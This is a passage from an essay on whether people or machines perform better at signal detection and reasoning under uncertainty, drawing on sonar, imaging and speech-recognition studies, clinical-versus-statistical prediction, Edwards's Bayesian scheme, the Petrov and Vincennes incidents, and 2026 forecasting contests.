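Even if people can see single photons, the effect should be about this small. Most photons that reach the eye never trigger a cell in the retina, and Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the photons in their experiment did. An observer who noticed every one of those and guessed on the other trials would score 6% + (94% ÷ 2) = 53%.

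Still, the evidence is thin. The observers scored 50.5% on trials where the camera had registered no photon, and the difference between that and 51.6% is about one standard error. No observer's results were significant alone, so the experimenters pooled all three. Observers did better (56%) when another photon had arrived within the previous ten seconds, but without a recent photon their overall score was not significantly above chance. The 2017 review mentions another single-photon experiment, in which people detected hardly any photons. The high-confidence answers are the best reason to think that people sometimes see a single photon.

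The apparatus may matter more to a system designer than the result. The experimenters relied on a camera to know when a photon was on its way, and the observers, after six to eight days of practice, did only slightly better than chance. An operator at a display hardly ever senses faint energy directly. A hydrophone or radar receiver detects it, and electronics amplify the signal until it is easy to see or hear. Sonar operators are therefore limited by noise rather than by the absolute thresholds that matter to a lookout on a ship's bridge.

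### A known tone in noise

Trained operators can find targets that are much weaker than the background noise. Kobus, Russotti and colleagues (1985), in *Detection and Recognition Performance of Sonar Operators in a Multimodal Task*, had nine US Navy sonar operators search a ten-degree sector for recorded targets. Each target began 20 decibels below the background noise and grew by 3 decibels a minute. On average, the operators found targets by ear at about −12 decibels, or roughly a sixteenth of the noise's power, and on a visual display at about −10 decibels, or roughly a tenth. This is possible because a target with less total power than the noise can still stand out at a few frequencies if its power is concentrated there.

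In the experiment by Kobus and colleagues, the average difference between finding targets by ear and by eye was not statistically significant, but the differences for individual targets were large. One of the five targets was hardest to find by eye, and another was hardest by ear. When operators had both sound and display, they did about as well as they had with whichever worked better for that target. The researchers did not run a machine on the same recordings. They also responded to each wrong report by telling the operator to continue, so mistakes had little consequence, and the experiment does not give a d′.

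Four years after the Fitts list, *The Detection of Signals in Noise* (Sherwin, Kodman and colleagues, 1955) compared people directly with a machine. The experimenters recorded tones in noise on magnetic tape and played the same tapes to four trained listeners and an electronic detector. The detector measured the power in a narrow band of frequencies, averaged it over a time suited to the length of the tone, and reported a tone whenever the average crossed a threshold. The experimenters set the threshold so that the detector found 60% of the tones, about the listeners' hit rate, and compared false alarms.

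| Length of tone | Listeners' hits | Listeners' false alarms per run | Circuit's hits | Circuit's false alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 seconds | 58% | 14 | 60% | 39 |
| 0.1 seconds | 61% | 9 | 60% | 21 |
| 0.3 seconds | 65% | 3 | 60% | 7 |
| 1 second | 59% | 12 | 60% | 18 |

The listeners won at every length, with about half as many false alarms overall. To put this in terms of d′, take the 0.3-second tones. One run contained about 2,000 independent stretches of noise in which a false alarm could occur. The listeners' 3 false alarms are a rate of 0.15%, which with 65% hits gives a d′ of about 3.35. The circuit's 7 are a rate of 0.35%, and its d′ is about 2.95. (These are rough values, because the power of the noise doesn't quite follow a bell curve.)

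The listeners and the circuit also made different mistakes. Seven bursts of noise on that tape set off the circuit, but across 16 runs the listeners responded to any of those bursts only once. Sherwin and colleagues modelled a listener as the same circuit with a threshold that varied by about 20%. This explained which tones the listeners missed, but it predicted roughly ten times as many false alarms as they raised, so the listeners were somehow rejecting noise that the circuit accepted.

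However, engineers could have built a better machine, even in 1955. Sherwin and colleagues designed theirs to imitate the ear, so its filter passed a band 60 cycles per second wide, roughly as hearing does. A 0.3-second tone fits into a band only a few cycles per second wide, so a filter designed to find that tone could have shut out most of the noise. The experiment therefore shows that people can beat a plausible electronic detector, which is useful to know when deciding whether to install one. Measuring how much room for improvement there was would require comparing the listeners with a different detector.

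### Efficiency against the ideal observer

The ideal observer is a calculated detector that uses all the information in the stimulus, so neither a person nor a machine can beat it. A person's efficiency is:

efficiency = (d′ of the person ÷ d′ of the ideal observer)²

An example shows why the ratio is squared. In an image with white noise, each pixel's noise is independent. If a signal brightens five pixels, each by one standard deviation of the noise, a detector that uses only one of them has a d′ of 1. The ideal observer adds all five, which multiplies the signal by 5 but the noise by only √5, because independent errors partly cancel. Its d′ is therefore 5 ÷ √5 = 2.24. A person with a d′ of 1.0 on these images has an efficiency of (1.0 ÷ 2.24)² = 20%, in effect using one pixel's worth of information out of five. To equal the ideal observer, they would need a signal with five times the energy.

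If the signal has a more complicated shape, the ideal observer multiplies each pixel by the brightness the signal should have there and adds up the results. Engineers call this template matching. A computer can do it exactly, provided somebody can write down the template.

*Human and Quasi-Bayesian Observers of Images Limited by Quantum Noise*, a 1994 review by Myers, Wagner and colleagues, collected experiments from medical imaging. When people knew exactly what to look for and where, and the noise was white, their efficiency was 30–50% across a range of tasks. This means they needed two to three times as much signal energy as the ideal observer to perform equally well, which is impressive for judgements made by eye.

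Efficiency fell to about 20% in the noise of a computed tomography (CT) scan. The scanner reconstructs a slice of the body from X-ray views at many angles. This correlates the noise in different pixels, so when one pixel is too bright, its neighbours tend to be too dark.

Correlated noise is an opportunity for a detector that can exploit it. Suppose a signal brightens pixel A by one standard deviation and leaves its neighbour B alone, and the noise in the two has a correlation of −0.894. Somebody who looks only at A has a d′ of 1. The ideal observer also looks at B, which contains no signal but does reveal most of the error in A. If B is too dark, A is probably too bright, so the ideal observer adds 0.894 times B to A. The noise that survives has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8) = 0.447, and d′ rises to 1 ÷ 0.447 = 2.24. The person who ignored B is back at 20%. (Real scans have weaker correlations,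 but over many pixels.)

People seem unable to make this compensation, which statisticians call prewhitening. Any image is a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and CT noise is strongest in the fine ones. Prewhitening turns down each level of detail according to how noisy it is. People may be unable to do this because human vision appears to group similar levels of detail into a limited number of channels, and a person cannot adjust the parts of a channel separately. Myers and colleagues report that the experimental results fit this explanation. Efficiency also fell steadily as experimenters concentrated more of the noise in fine detail.

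People also do badly when the evidence is spread out and uncertain. They can find a regular grid of bright points in noise quite well, but their performance drops significantly if the experimenter shifts each point randomly. It also drops with large random dot patterns, mirror symmetry in random patterns, and liver disease that is diffuse rather than in one spot. Myers and colleagues suspect that people lack the memory or time to combine so many measurements, and suggest using machines as aids in such cases.

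Uncertainty about which of several compact signals is present hurts people no more than it hurts the ideal observer, so they remain about 50% efficient. When the background is lumpy and varies from image to image, people perform about as well as the best detector limited to weighted sums of pixels. In one experiment with CT images built from only eight views, people matched the computed ideal observer at some settings. Myers and colleagues took this as a sign that their computed observer was not truly ideal, since people rarely exceed 50% efficiency even in the simplest tasks. When the objects vary, ideal performance is hard to calculate and even harder to achieve with a machine.

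A person can't detect signals better than a machine when the machine's designer knows the signal and the noise exactly, but may well do so when the designer has to guess at either. A computer can also process an image before a person looks at it. This can't add information, but it can rearrange the existing information into a form the person can use. Such processing dramatically improved human performance on one type of blurred image, in which the signal had spread thinly over a wide area.

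### Distorted pictures

People recognise dogs in fog, at odd angles and behind fences, even though nobody can write down a template for "dog". For many years, software that did well on clean photographs failed on blurred or noisy ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies, beginning in 2018, in which people vastly outperformed the models of the time.

Developers then began training models on enormous collections of web pictures, and scores on the standard distortion tests rose sharply. The web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so the models might have become robust, or they might simply have been trained on those distortions. Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs with similar colours. Another reduces it to bent vertical lines.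 The others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, shift its segments and colours as if the file were corrupt, or lighten and darken alternate squares. Each distortion comes in five strengths.

Li and colleagues compared 19 students with 58 vision models at sorting pictures into 16 categories, such as bird, boat or chair. They also ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of the task. The students completed 11,400 trials in a dark laboratory, where they saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. The best model was far more accurate than the best person for stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. The two were about equally accurate for the mosaic, the corrupt-file effect and the vertical lines, though people beat every model on the vertical lines at full strength.

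Comparing the best student with the best model probably favours the student. Each student did 600 trials, or about 20 for each distortion at each strength if the trials were evenly divided. The highest of 19 scores on so few trials will include some luck, whereas a model's score is based on thousands of pictures. But the comparison covers only the best models. People outperformed most of the 58 models on the mosaic and corrupt-file pictures, so an engineer who picks an ordinary model can't assume that it will match an operator.

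The pictures also contained more information than anybody was using. Li and colleagues trained one large model on 336,000 pictures with these same distortions, and its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers. The trained model serves roughly as an ideal observer, showing what a detector can do when its designer knows the distortion in advance. Neither operators nor machines have such training when they meet a new kind of interference.

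People can still recognise blurred pictures better than machines. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an older set of distorted pictures and ranked its 65 conditions by how much they lowered human accuracy. While models were typically more accurate on clean or nearly clean pictures, people often did better when strong blur made the pictures hard but not impossible to recognise. Only four people saw each condition, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Xu and colleagues also found that people tend to fail on the same pictures as each other, and that no model's failures resembled a person's as closely as another person's did. LAION-C gave a similar result.

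An operator sometimes needs to judge the sensor as well as the scene, for example to notice that a lens has gone out of focus. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested a similar skill by showing models a distorted picture and asking them to choose the type and severity of the distortion from four options. The best of 18 models got 61.9% right. Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 pictures, and their majority vote got 65.7%.

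The narrow human lead that Goyal and colleagues report is doubtful. The 65.7% leaves out 23 pictures on which the three people all gave different answers, and counting those as wrong would lower it to about 60%. The model's figure also comes from one answer per picture rather than a vote of three. One person and the best model in the test were about equally good, and neither was very reliable. Of the 18 models tested, 17 were ones anyone can download, and the only proprietary one, GPT-5.4, has since been superseded, so the test provides little evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

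### Speech in noise

Speech recognition has reversed in the same way, as an experiment with older and newer recognisers shows. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe noisy English recordings, then gave the same recordings to seven speech recognisers. The speech ranged from slightly weaker than the noise (−2.5 decibels) to ten times as powerful (10 decibels). The table shows the percentage of words correct, minus a penalty for words that nobody said, for people and five of the recognisers. QuartzNet and wav2vec2 date from around 2020, and the others are more recent. The last column is for noisy speech after a program called NCSN++M had tried to remove the noise.

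| Listener | Clean speech | Noisy speech | Noisy speech after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 83.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% |

Noise worsened QuartzNet's score by 36 points, people's by 9.5 and Parakeet's by only 2. People therefore kept their old advantage over QuartzNet, but not over Parakeet. They could pause and replay the recordings as often as they liked, so they weren't short of time. They made some mistakes on clean speech, which suggests that part of the gap comes from spelling, typing or attention rather than hearing. But the gap between people and Parakeet grows from 2 points on clean speech to 9 on noisy speech, so noise accounts for most of the gap on noisy speech.

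The newer recognisers have learned from huge amounts of noisy speech, and they also use knowledge of which words tend to follow which. Because of this knowledge, when Whisper can't make out what somebody said, it may write something plausible that nobody said, or repeat a phrase over and over. In the worst case it produced more than 20 errors for every word spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues scored any such transcript as zero, because otherwise a handful of them would have dominated the averages. The people in the experiment were told to mark speech they could not understand. An operator reading a radio transcript would much rather see a gap than an invented heading.

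The clean-up column shows that removing noise helped the two older recognisers but made both people and the best recognisers perform worse. All five clean-up programs had this effect. They presumably removed parts of the speech along with the noise, or left artefacts that neither people nor recent recognisers had met before. The program that hurt people most, lowering their score to 69%, scored best on an automatic measure of how pleasant the recordings sounded. Processing helped people with some blurred medical images but hurt them here, so the only safe course for designers is to test it on the people who will use it.

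Speech recognisers still fail badly in some conditions. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed speech to eleven current systems in real time. On recordings from a distant microphone in a room where several other people were talking, the systems got between 39% and 95% of words wrong, mostly by leaving them out. The study did not test human listeners on those recordings, so it does not show whether people would do better. Following one voice among several is a familiar human skill, but people in a room have the advantages of hearing with two ears and being able to turn towards the speaker, which they would lose when listening to the recording.

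Some failures come from detecting speech rather than recognising words. Many systems put a small detector in front of the recogniser to check whether anybody is speaking, and discard the sound if it detects no speech. With one such detector, Whisper's error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. That test used 16 messages from a single speaker, but results were similar for recordings of 107 speakers, with an error rate of 11.5% in one set-up and 42.9% when the detector discarded sound.

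In signal-detection terms, a detector like this may have too strict a criterion for "speech". Mansoor and colleagues relaxed the corresponding setting on another recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, and the share of whispered words it left out fell from 32.2% to 5.7%. Errors on ordinary speech did not rise, and the system did not start producing text during silence. Anyone comparing that system with a person before the change would have concluded that machines are bad at recognising whispers, but most of the missing words had never reached the recogniser.

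### Signals that come every few seconds

Targets were frequent in all these comparisons. Sherwin's listeners heard a tone every two to ten seconds. In LAION-C, every picture contained an object from one of 16 known categories, so observers never had to decide whether anything was there. A sonar operator may wait days for a submarine, and it may not be a type that anyone has listed.

Rare signals make the task harder for both the listeners and the circuit. Sherwin's runs with 0.3-second tones lasted about ten minutes, so the listeners' 3 false alarms per run amount to about 18 an hour, and the circuit's 7 to about 42. Either rate would be intolerable on a watch with no submarines. A listener would presumably become more cautious, and an engineer could raise the circuit's threshold, but the listener and the circuit would then miss more real tones. The listener's detection would also tend to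 decline during the watch, unlike the circuit's. A fair test of the AN/SQS-510's automatic detection would give the operator and the detector the same long recordings of mostly empty sea, with a few contacts to find.

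## Are people better at reasoning under uncertainty?

A sonar operator who gets a contact after days without one has to decide what it is. The operator must judge what each piece of evidence means, such as whether a steady hum is more typical of a submarine or a trawler, and combine the hum with the contact's speed, its course and last week's intelligence. They must also notice if something unusual, such as a naval exercise, has made the normal signs misleading.

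Fitts and colleagues credited people with inductive reasoning and judgement but did not separate the abilities involved, and people are better at some than others. They are poor at combining evidence, and simple formulas have matched or beaten them at it since the 1920s. People used to be indispensable for judging what a piece of evidence means, but AI forecasters have now roughly caught up with professionals. It is harder to tell how well people notice exceptions, because the best-known evidence consists of famous incidents.

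### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines both. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues. The expert may be a parole board member or an admissions officer as well as a doctor. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the data into a prediction.

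One early comparison came from the Illinois parole system of the 1920s. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess chose 21 facts about a prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess gave each prisoner one point for every favourable fact. Using records of 1,000 men, he compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

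| Predictor | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points, with ten or more counting as a good risk | 86% | 51% |

The points matched or beat both psychiatrists in both columns. They also classified every man, while the psychiatrists could avoid the hardest cases by answering "uncertain".

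Meehl found about 20 such studies. The experts did better in only one, and Grove and Meehl note a correction to that one. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the results of many more studies and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis. Recht gives one breakdown of the 136 predictions they examined: the formula won by at least five percentage points in 46%, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the experts won clearly in less than 6%. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues analysed 48 predictions and found that statistical methods did better in 52% and experts in 10%. Near-ties are common, and much of the case for a formula is that it rarely does much worse than an expert.

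Many clinicians objected that each person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because that person's own life determines whether they reoffend. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill had a good answer to this kind of objection, which was that if every patient is unique, a doctor can't learn anything from previous patients either.

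Recht argues that formulas outperform people almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 sonar contacts give identical readings and 30 of them turn out to be submarines. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a submarine counts as 1 and anything else as 0, and lower is better. Forecasting 30% for every contact scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Forecasting 10% for every contact scores 0.25, and so does forecasting 50%. An expert who wavers at random between 10% and 50% also scores 0.25 on average, because the identical readings give no basis for telling the contacts apart. The best forecast is the actual rate, which can be estimated from a table of past cases.

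The weak point is the table of past contacts. A navy may have recorded only a handful of such contacts, and an experienced operator might guess the rate better than a table with three entries. The table is also useful only if future contacts resemble past ones. Recht points out that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as populations change. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk scores can remain in use for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Submarines change too, and their builders try to eliminate the signs that revealed earlier ones.

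### Do people revise their beliefs enough?

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards worked on a problem for which there were no tables at all: how to tell from scattered reports whether a country was about to start a war. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, used Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest when written with odds. Odds of 1 to 99 mean one chance in a hundred. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more likely it would be if one hypothesis were true than if the other were. Then:

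odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

To see whether people follow this rule, Edwards and his student Lawrence Phillips told volunteers about bags of 1,000 poker chips. In one version, some bags were 60% blue and 40% red, and others were the reverse. The experimenters chose a bag at random and drew chips from it, putting each one back. After every draw, the volunteers estimated the chance that the bag was mostly blue.

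In the 60–40 version of the task, a blue chip is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 times as likely to be drawn from the mostly blue bag as from the mostly red one, and each red chip cancels one blue. A lead of 25 blue chips therefore gives odds of 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000 to 1, which is a probability above 99.99%. Edwards reports that even with leads as large as 25, people estimated only 80–90%. A lead of about four chips would justify 85%.

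Edwards called this conservatism, but people did not always revise too little. Phillips and Edwards measured how much weight one group of 12 volunteers gave the chips by calculating the power to which they were in effect raising the correct likelihood ratio. A power of 1 would be perfect, a higher power means they revised too much, and a lower power means they revised too little. The power was 1.42 for bags with a 55% majority, 0.52 for 70% and 0.32 for 85%.

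| Majority colour in the bag | Correct likelihood ratio for one chip | Ratio people in effect used |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 1.7 |

People treated weak and strong evidence almost alike. They gave slightly too much weight to chips that were barely informative and far too little to chips that were highly informative. This could be a serious fault in an operator, who must pick out a few strong signs from many weak ones. The poker-chip task is artificial, though, and psychologists later debated what caused conservatism and whether it was real.

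### People estimate, the machine multiplies

Edwards proposed that people should judge the evidence and a computer should combine it, because "arithmetic should never be done by men when there is a machine handy". Edwards, Phillips and colleagues published the scheme in a journal article, *Probabilistic information processing systems* (1968).

On a sonar watch, the operator could judge each observation while a computer updates the odds. Somebody first lists the hypotheses, "submarine" and "no submarine", and sets the starting odds of a submarine at 1 to 99. When an observation arrives, the operator ignores how likely a submarine is and estimates only the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the observation would be with a submarine there than without one. The computer multiplies the current odds by that ratio, and the process repeats with the next observation.

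| Observation | Operator's likelihood ratio | Odds of a submarine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| A steady low tone | 4 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| A course towards the convoy | 3 | 12 to 99 | 11% |
| Silence as a helicopter approaches | 5 | 60 to 99 | 38% |

The contact is still probably not a submarine, but a 38% chance may well justify sending the helicopter to look. Someone who revised about as timidly as the volunteers did with the 70% bags would multiply the odds by the square root of 60 (about 7.7) instead of by 60, and arrive at a 7% chance.

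Asking for a ratio is important. The experimenters first tried to estimate the probability of each report outright, but couldn't. Edwards gives the example of a report about a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag and candied flowers. Specifying edelweiss instead of flowers makes the report less probable, whether or not war is coming, because it is more detailed. This irrelevant detail cancels out in a ratio.

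Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. Suppose the Soviet army cancels all leave and Moscow recalls its diplomats. These events tend to occur together, but if that is only because both precede a war, the computer can multiply their ratios. It can't multiply them when a murder suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left, because together the two facts are stronger evidence than the product of their ratios indicates. Two alarms from one faulty hydrophone are weaker evidence than the product indicates. In such cases the operator must judge each observation in light of the earlier ones, and so does some of the combining that Edwards wanted to take away from people.

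### Did the scheme work?

For the main trial, Edwards invented a history of the world up to 1975 and spent about ten hours teaching it to students. The 34 who took part then read reports from a missile-warning radar, an intelligence service and photographic satellites, and judged whether various wars were about to break out. Each of the 18 scenarios had 60 reports, most of which were almost uninformative.

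Eight students estimated likelihood ratios, which a computer multiplied. The rest combined the reports in their heads. Ten gave running odds, ten named a fair price for insurance against each war, and six gave probabilities. The groups largely agreed on the direction of the evidence but not on its strength. On the fitted trend lines, when the computer's odds in favour of a war were 99 to 1, the odds were 4.6 to 1 for students giving probabilities, 4.0 to 1 for those giving odds, and 1.9 to 1 for those pricing insurance.

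Edwards concluded that the scheme was at least twice as efficient as its nearest rival, meaning that it drew more certainty from the same reports. But odds of 99 to 1 are better than 4 to 1 only if the evidence justifies them, and the scenarios had no correct answers to check them against. The reports were also deliberately unrelated to one another, which suits a scheme that combines them by multiplication. Edwards acknowledged this and thought the advantage might be smaller in a crisis that unfolded step by step.

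A smaller experiment by Phillips did have correct answers. Six people saw pairs of letters and judged whether they came from the beginnings or the ends of words. When they estimated the odds themselves, they were far too cautious. Their odds were about a twentieth of the correct figure for beginnings and less than a thousandth for endings. When a computer multiplied their likelihood ratios instead, the odds were closer to the correct ones, but only after Phillips had corrected for a bias towards "beginning". Without that correction, one set of results favoured the wrong answer.

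This bias is a weakness in the scheme because a computer multiplies it along with the evidence. In the second round of estimates, one person's trend line put letter pairs that should have been neutral at 1.72 to 1 in favour of "beginning". Ten such pairs would produce odds of 1.72¹⁰, or about 227 to 1, even though they provide no evidence. A designer would have to check each operator against cases with known answers before trusting the total.

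Other early trials had mixed results. In a task where people worked out which of three targets an enemy was bombing, Kaplan and Newman found that the scheme favoured the right target sooner than unaided judgement. When they and a colleague made the task more complicated, it did slightly worse.

Edwards also tested whether people should see the computer's running total. Eleven of the students judged more scenarios, and those who could see the total moved the odds only about 65% as far, on a logarithmic scale, as those who could not. They were apparently adjusting their estimates until the total looked right. The exact figure is unreliable because one student in a group of six was erratic, but the result supports hiding the total from whoever judges the evidence.

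This is good evidence for leaving the arithmetic to a machine, but weaker evidence that people can supply accurate ratios. Edwards preferred to count past cases wherever records existed, so the operator's share of the work would shrink as the navy recorded more contacts.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that an expert could sometimes know better than a formula. In the example that Recht retells, a table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday. Someone who knows that Glotz has a broken leg, which the table doesn't account for, will put the chance near zero. An operator may likewise know about a storm or a dredger that the software has no data on.

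Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the broken-leg condition into mathematical form. The condition requires some chance that the algorithm misses a real signal and the person finds it, and some chance that the algorithm raises a false alarm and the person rejects it. It is easy to satisfy because any chance above zero is enough, and it doesn't limit how often people see broken legs that aren't there.

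When a person overrules a yes-or-no verdict, exactly one of the two is right. Overruling therefore raises accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they do it. Suppose a detector is right about 900 contacts out of 1,000 and the operator overrules it on 60. If the operator is right about 20 of those and wrong about 40, the total falls to 900 + 20 − 40 = 880. All 20 successes are genuine, and any of them would make a good story about human judgement. Meehl's solution was to keep count of how often experts are right when they insist that a case is different. (If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, a designer must weigh the costs as well.)

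### Petrov and the Vincennes

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command centre that received data from missile-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

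Petrov's reasoning fits the broken-leg argument well, because he knew something the detector did not use about how a nuclear war would probably start. He also avoided an error that a careless user of Edwards's scheme could make. Suppose each launch report is ten times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. Five independent reports would multiply the odds of an attack by 100,000. But a single patch of sunlit cloud could produce all five, and they would then be little stronger evidence than one report.

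Some people do not doubt a confident warning. When Edwards included a highly reliable report of a missile heading for New York in an early version of the war simulation, the students could not accept that the next intelligence report did not mention the city's destruction. The experimenters then removed such warnings.

Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a false alarm for good reasons. It doesn't show how often people would do so, or whether Petrov would have recognised a real attack. No real attack came, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time. In signal-detection terms, every Cold War warning was a noise-only trial, so there is no hit rate from which to calculate d′. The base rate of nuclear attack was also so low that almost any warning was likely to be false.

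The opposite happened on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and its destruction. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

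The flight had left late, from an airfield that fighters also used, and did not answer radio warnings, so the crew had some apparent reason to think it was not an ordinary flight. They were expecting an attack and read the altitude as consistent with one. Edwards hoped to prevent this kind of contamination by hiding the running total. Unlike the crew, who became too sure, the students in that experiment became too cautious.

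The equipment's data were correct but hard to read. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude figures on a small screen. The system had also changed the airliner's track number during the approach. According to one later explanation, someone who asked about the old number may have received the altitude of a different aircraft, which really was descending.

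A single disaster like this can reveal a fault that designers should fix, such as the missing altitude trend, even if nobody knows how often that fault misleads people. But one disaster can't show that crews in general misread good data. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same airliner and decided it was not a threat. To measure how often crews make this mistake, the navy would have to test many crews in simulated approaches by both fighters and airliners.

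### Forecasting contests in 2026

Forecasting contests provide large numbers of scored judgements, which famous incidents can't. Organisers ask forecasters to give probabilities for future events, such as how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter, and score them once the answers are known. A forecaster has to find evidence, judge what it means, combine it and watch for exceptions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In the table, a score of zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

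| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals beat the bots by statistically significant margins in three of the first four rounds, but the latest round was a statistical tie (p = 0.935). In that round, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Using many bots did not make up for including weak ones, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

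Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places, the first time an AI had won (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people. By August 2026, he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville, 2026), when a bot was leading the Cup and people were second and third.

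Ranks in the Cup partly reflect how many questions entrants answer. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. But it was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so it had mostly beaten entrants who answered fewer. The bots that won in 2026 also finished ahead of the people who answered most of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI models with elite human forecasters on its own set of questions, concluded in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

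These results weaken Edwards's reason for having people judge evidence. In 1966, no machine could judge how an increase in Soviet production of parachutes and military boots affected the chance of war. AI systems can now read such reports and turn them into probabilities about as well as professional forecasters.

However, contest questions differ in some ways from the questions operators face. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) identifies conditional forecasts as an open problem, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Operators constantly need conditional forecasts to decide what to do. For example, a sonar crew may want to know where a submarine will go if their ship starts transmitting.

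Average scores are also a poor guide to who notices exceptions. A forecaster who knows about Glotz's broken leg and says 0% instead of 90% improves their Brier score on that question by 0.81. Being 0.01 worse on each of 81 ordinary questions cancels that gain. A contest could therefore end in a tie even if one side were much better at spotting such exceptions.

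## Are people better at organising what is sensed into concepts?

A sonar operator facing several hundred lines on a display must first work out how many ships there are, whereas the organisers of a forecasting contest decide the possible answers in advance. One vessel's engine, propeller and pumps produce many lines, so the operator has to group the lines by vessel. The operator should also recognise the same vessel the next day, when it is moving faster and its lines have shifted. Occasionally the lines fit nothing in the operator's training, and somebody has to think of a new explanation.

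Conceptual organisation covers grouping readings into one thing or event, recognising it under changed conditions, and forming a new explanation when no known category fits. In 2023 people were well ahead of machines on tests of abstract concepts. By the end of 2026 AI systems had caught up at working out unfamiliar rules, though they still made odd mistakes about simple pictures. People's record is also mixed, since trained crews can hold on to a wrong explanation for hours.

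### Squareness, triangularity and pictures

The dusty car in the 1951 list is an example of stimulus generalisation, which means responding in the same way to a thing even when its appearance changes. Fitts and colleagues added that people easily grasp abstract qualities such as squareness and triangularity, even though triangles come in endless shapes.

They turned this into advice for designers. People size up a complex situation quickly, they wrote, especially when the data appear as "pictorial" displays or familiar patterns. For example, if all the needles in a row of dials point straight up in normal running, a single tilted needle breaks the pattern. But they also expected a limit to how much one display should hold. A symbol on a radar screen could show four facts about an aircraft by its colour, size, brightness and shape, and two more by its position. Nobody knew whether a controller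 could use all six at once, so the group proposed an experiment.

The advice implies that the human ability depends partly on the display, as the Vincennes crew's trouble with altitude figures illustrates.

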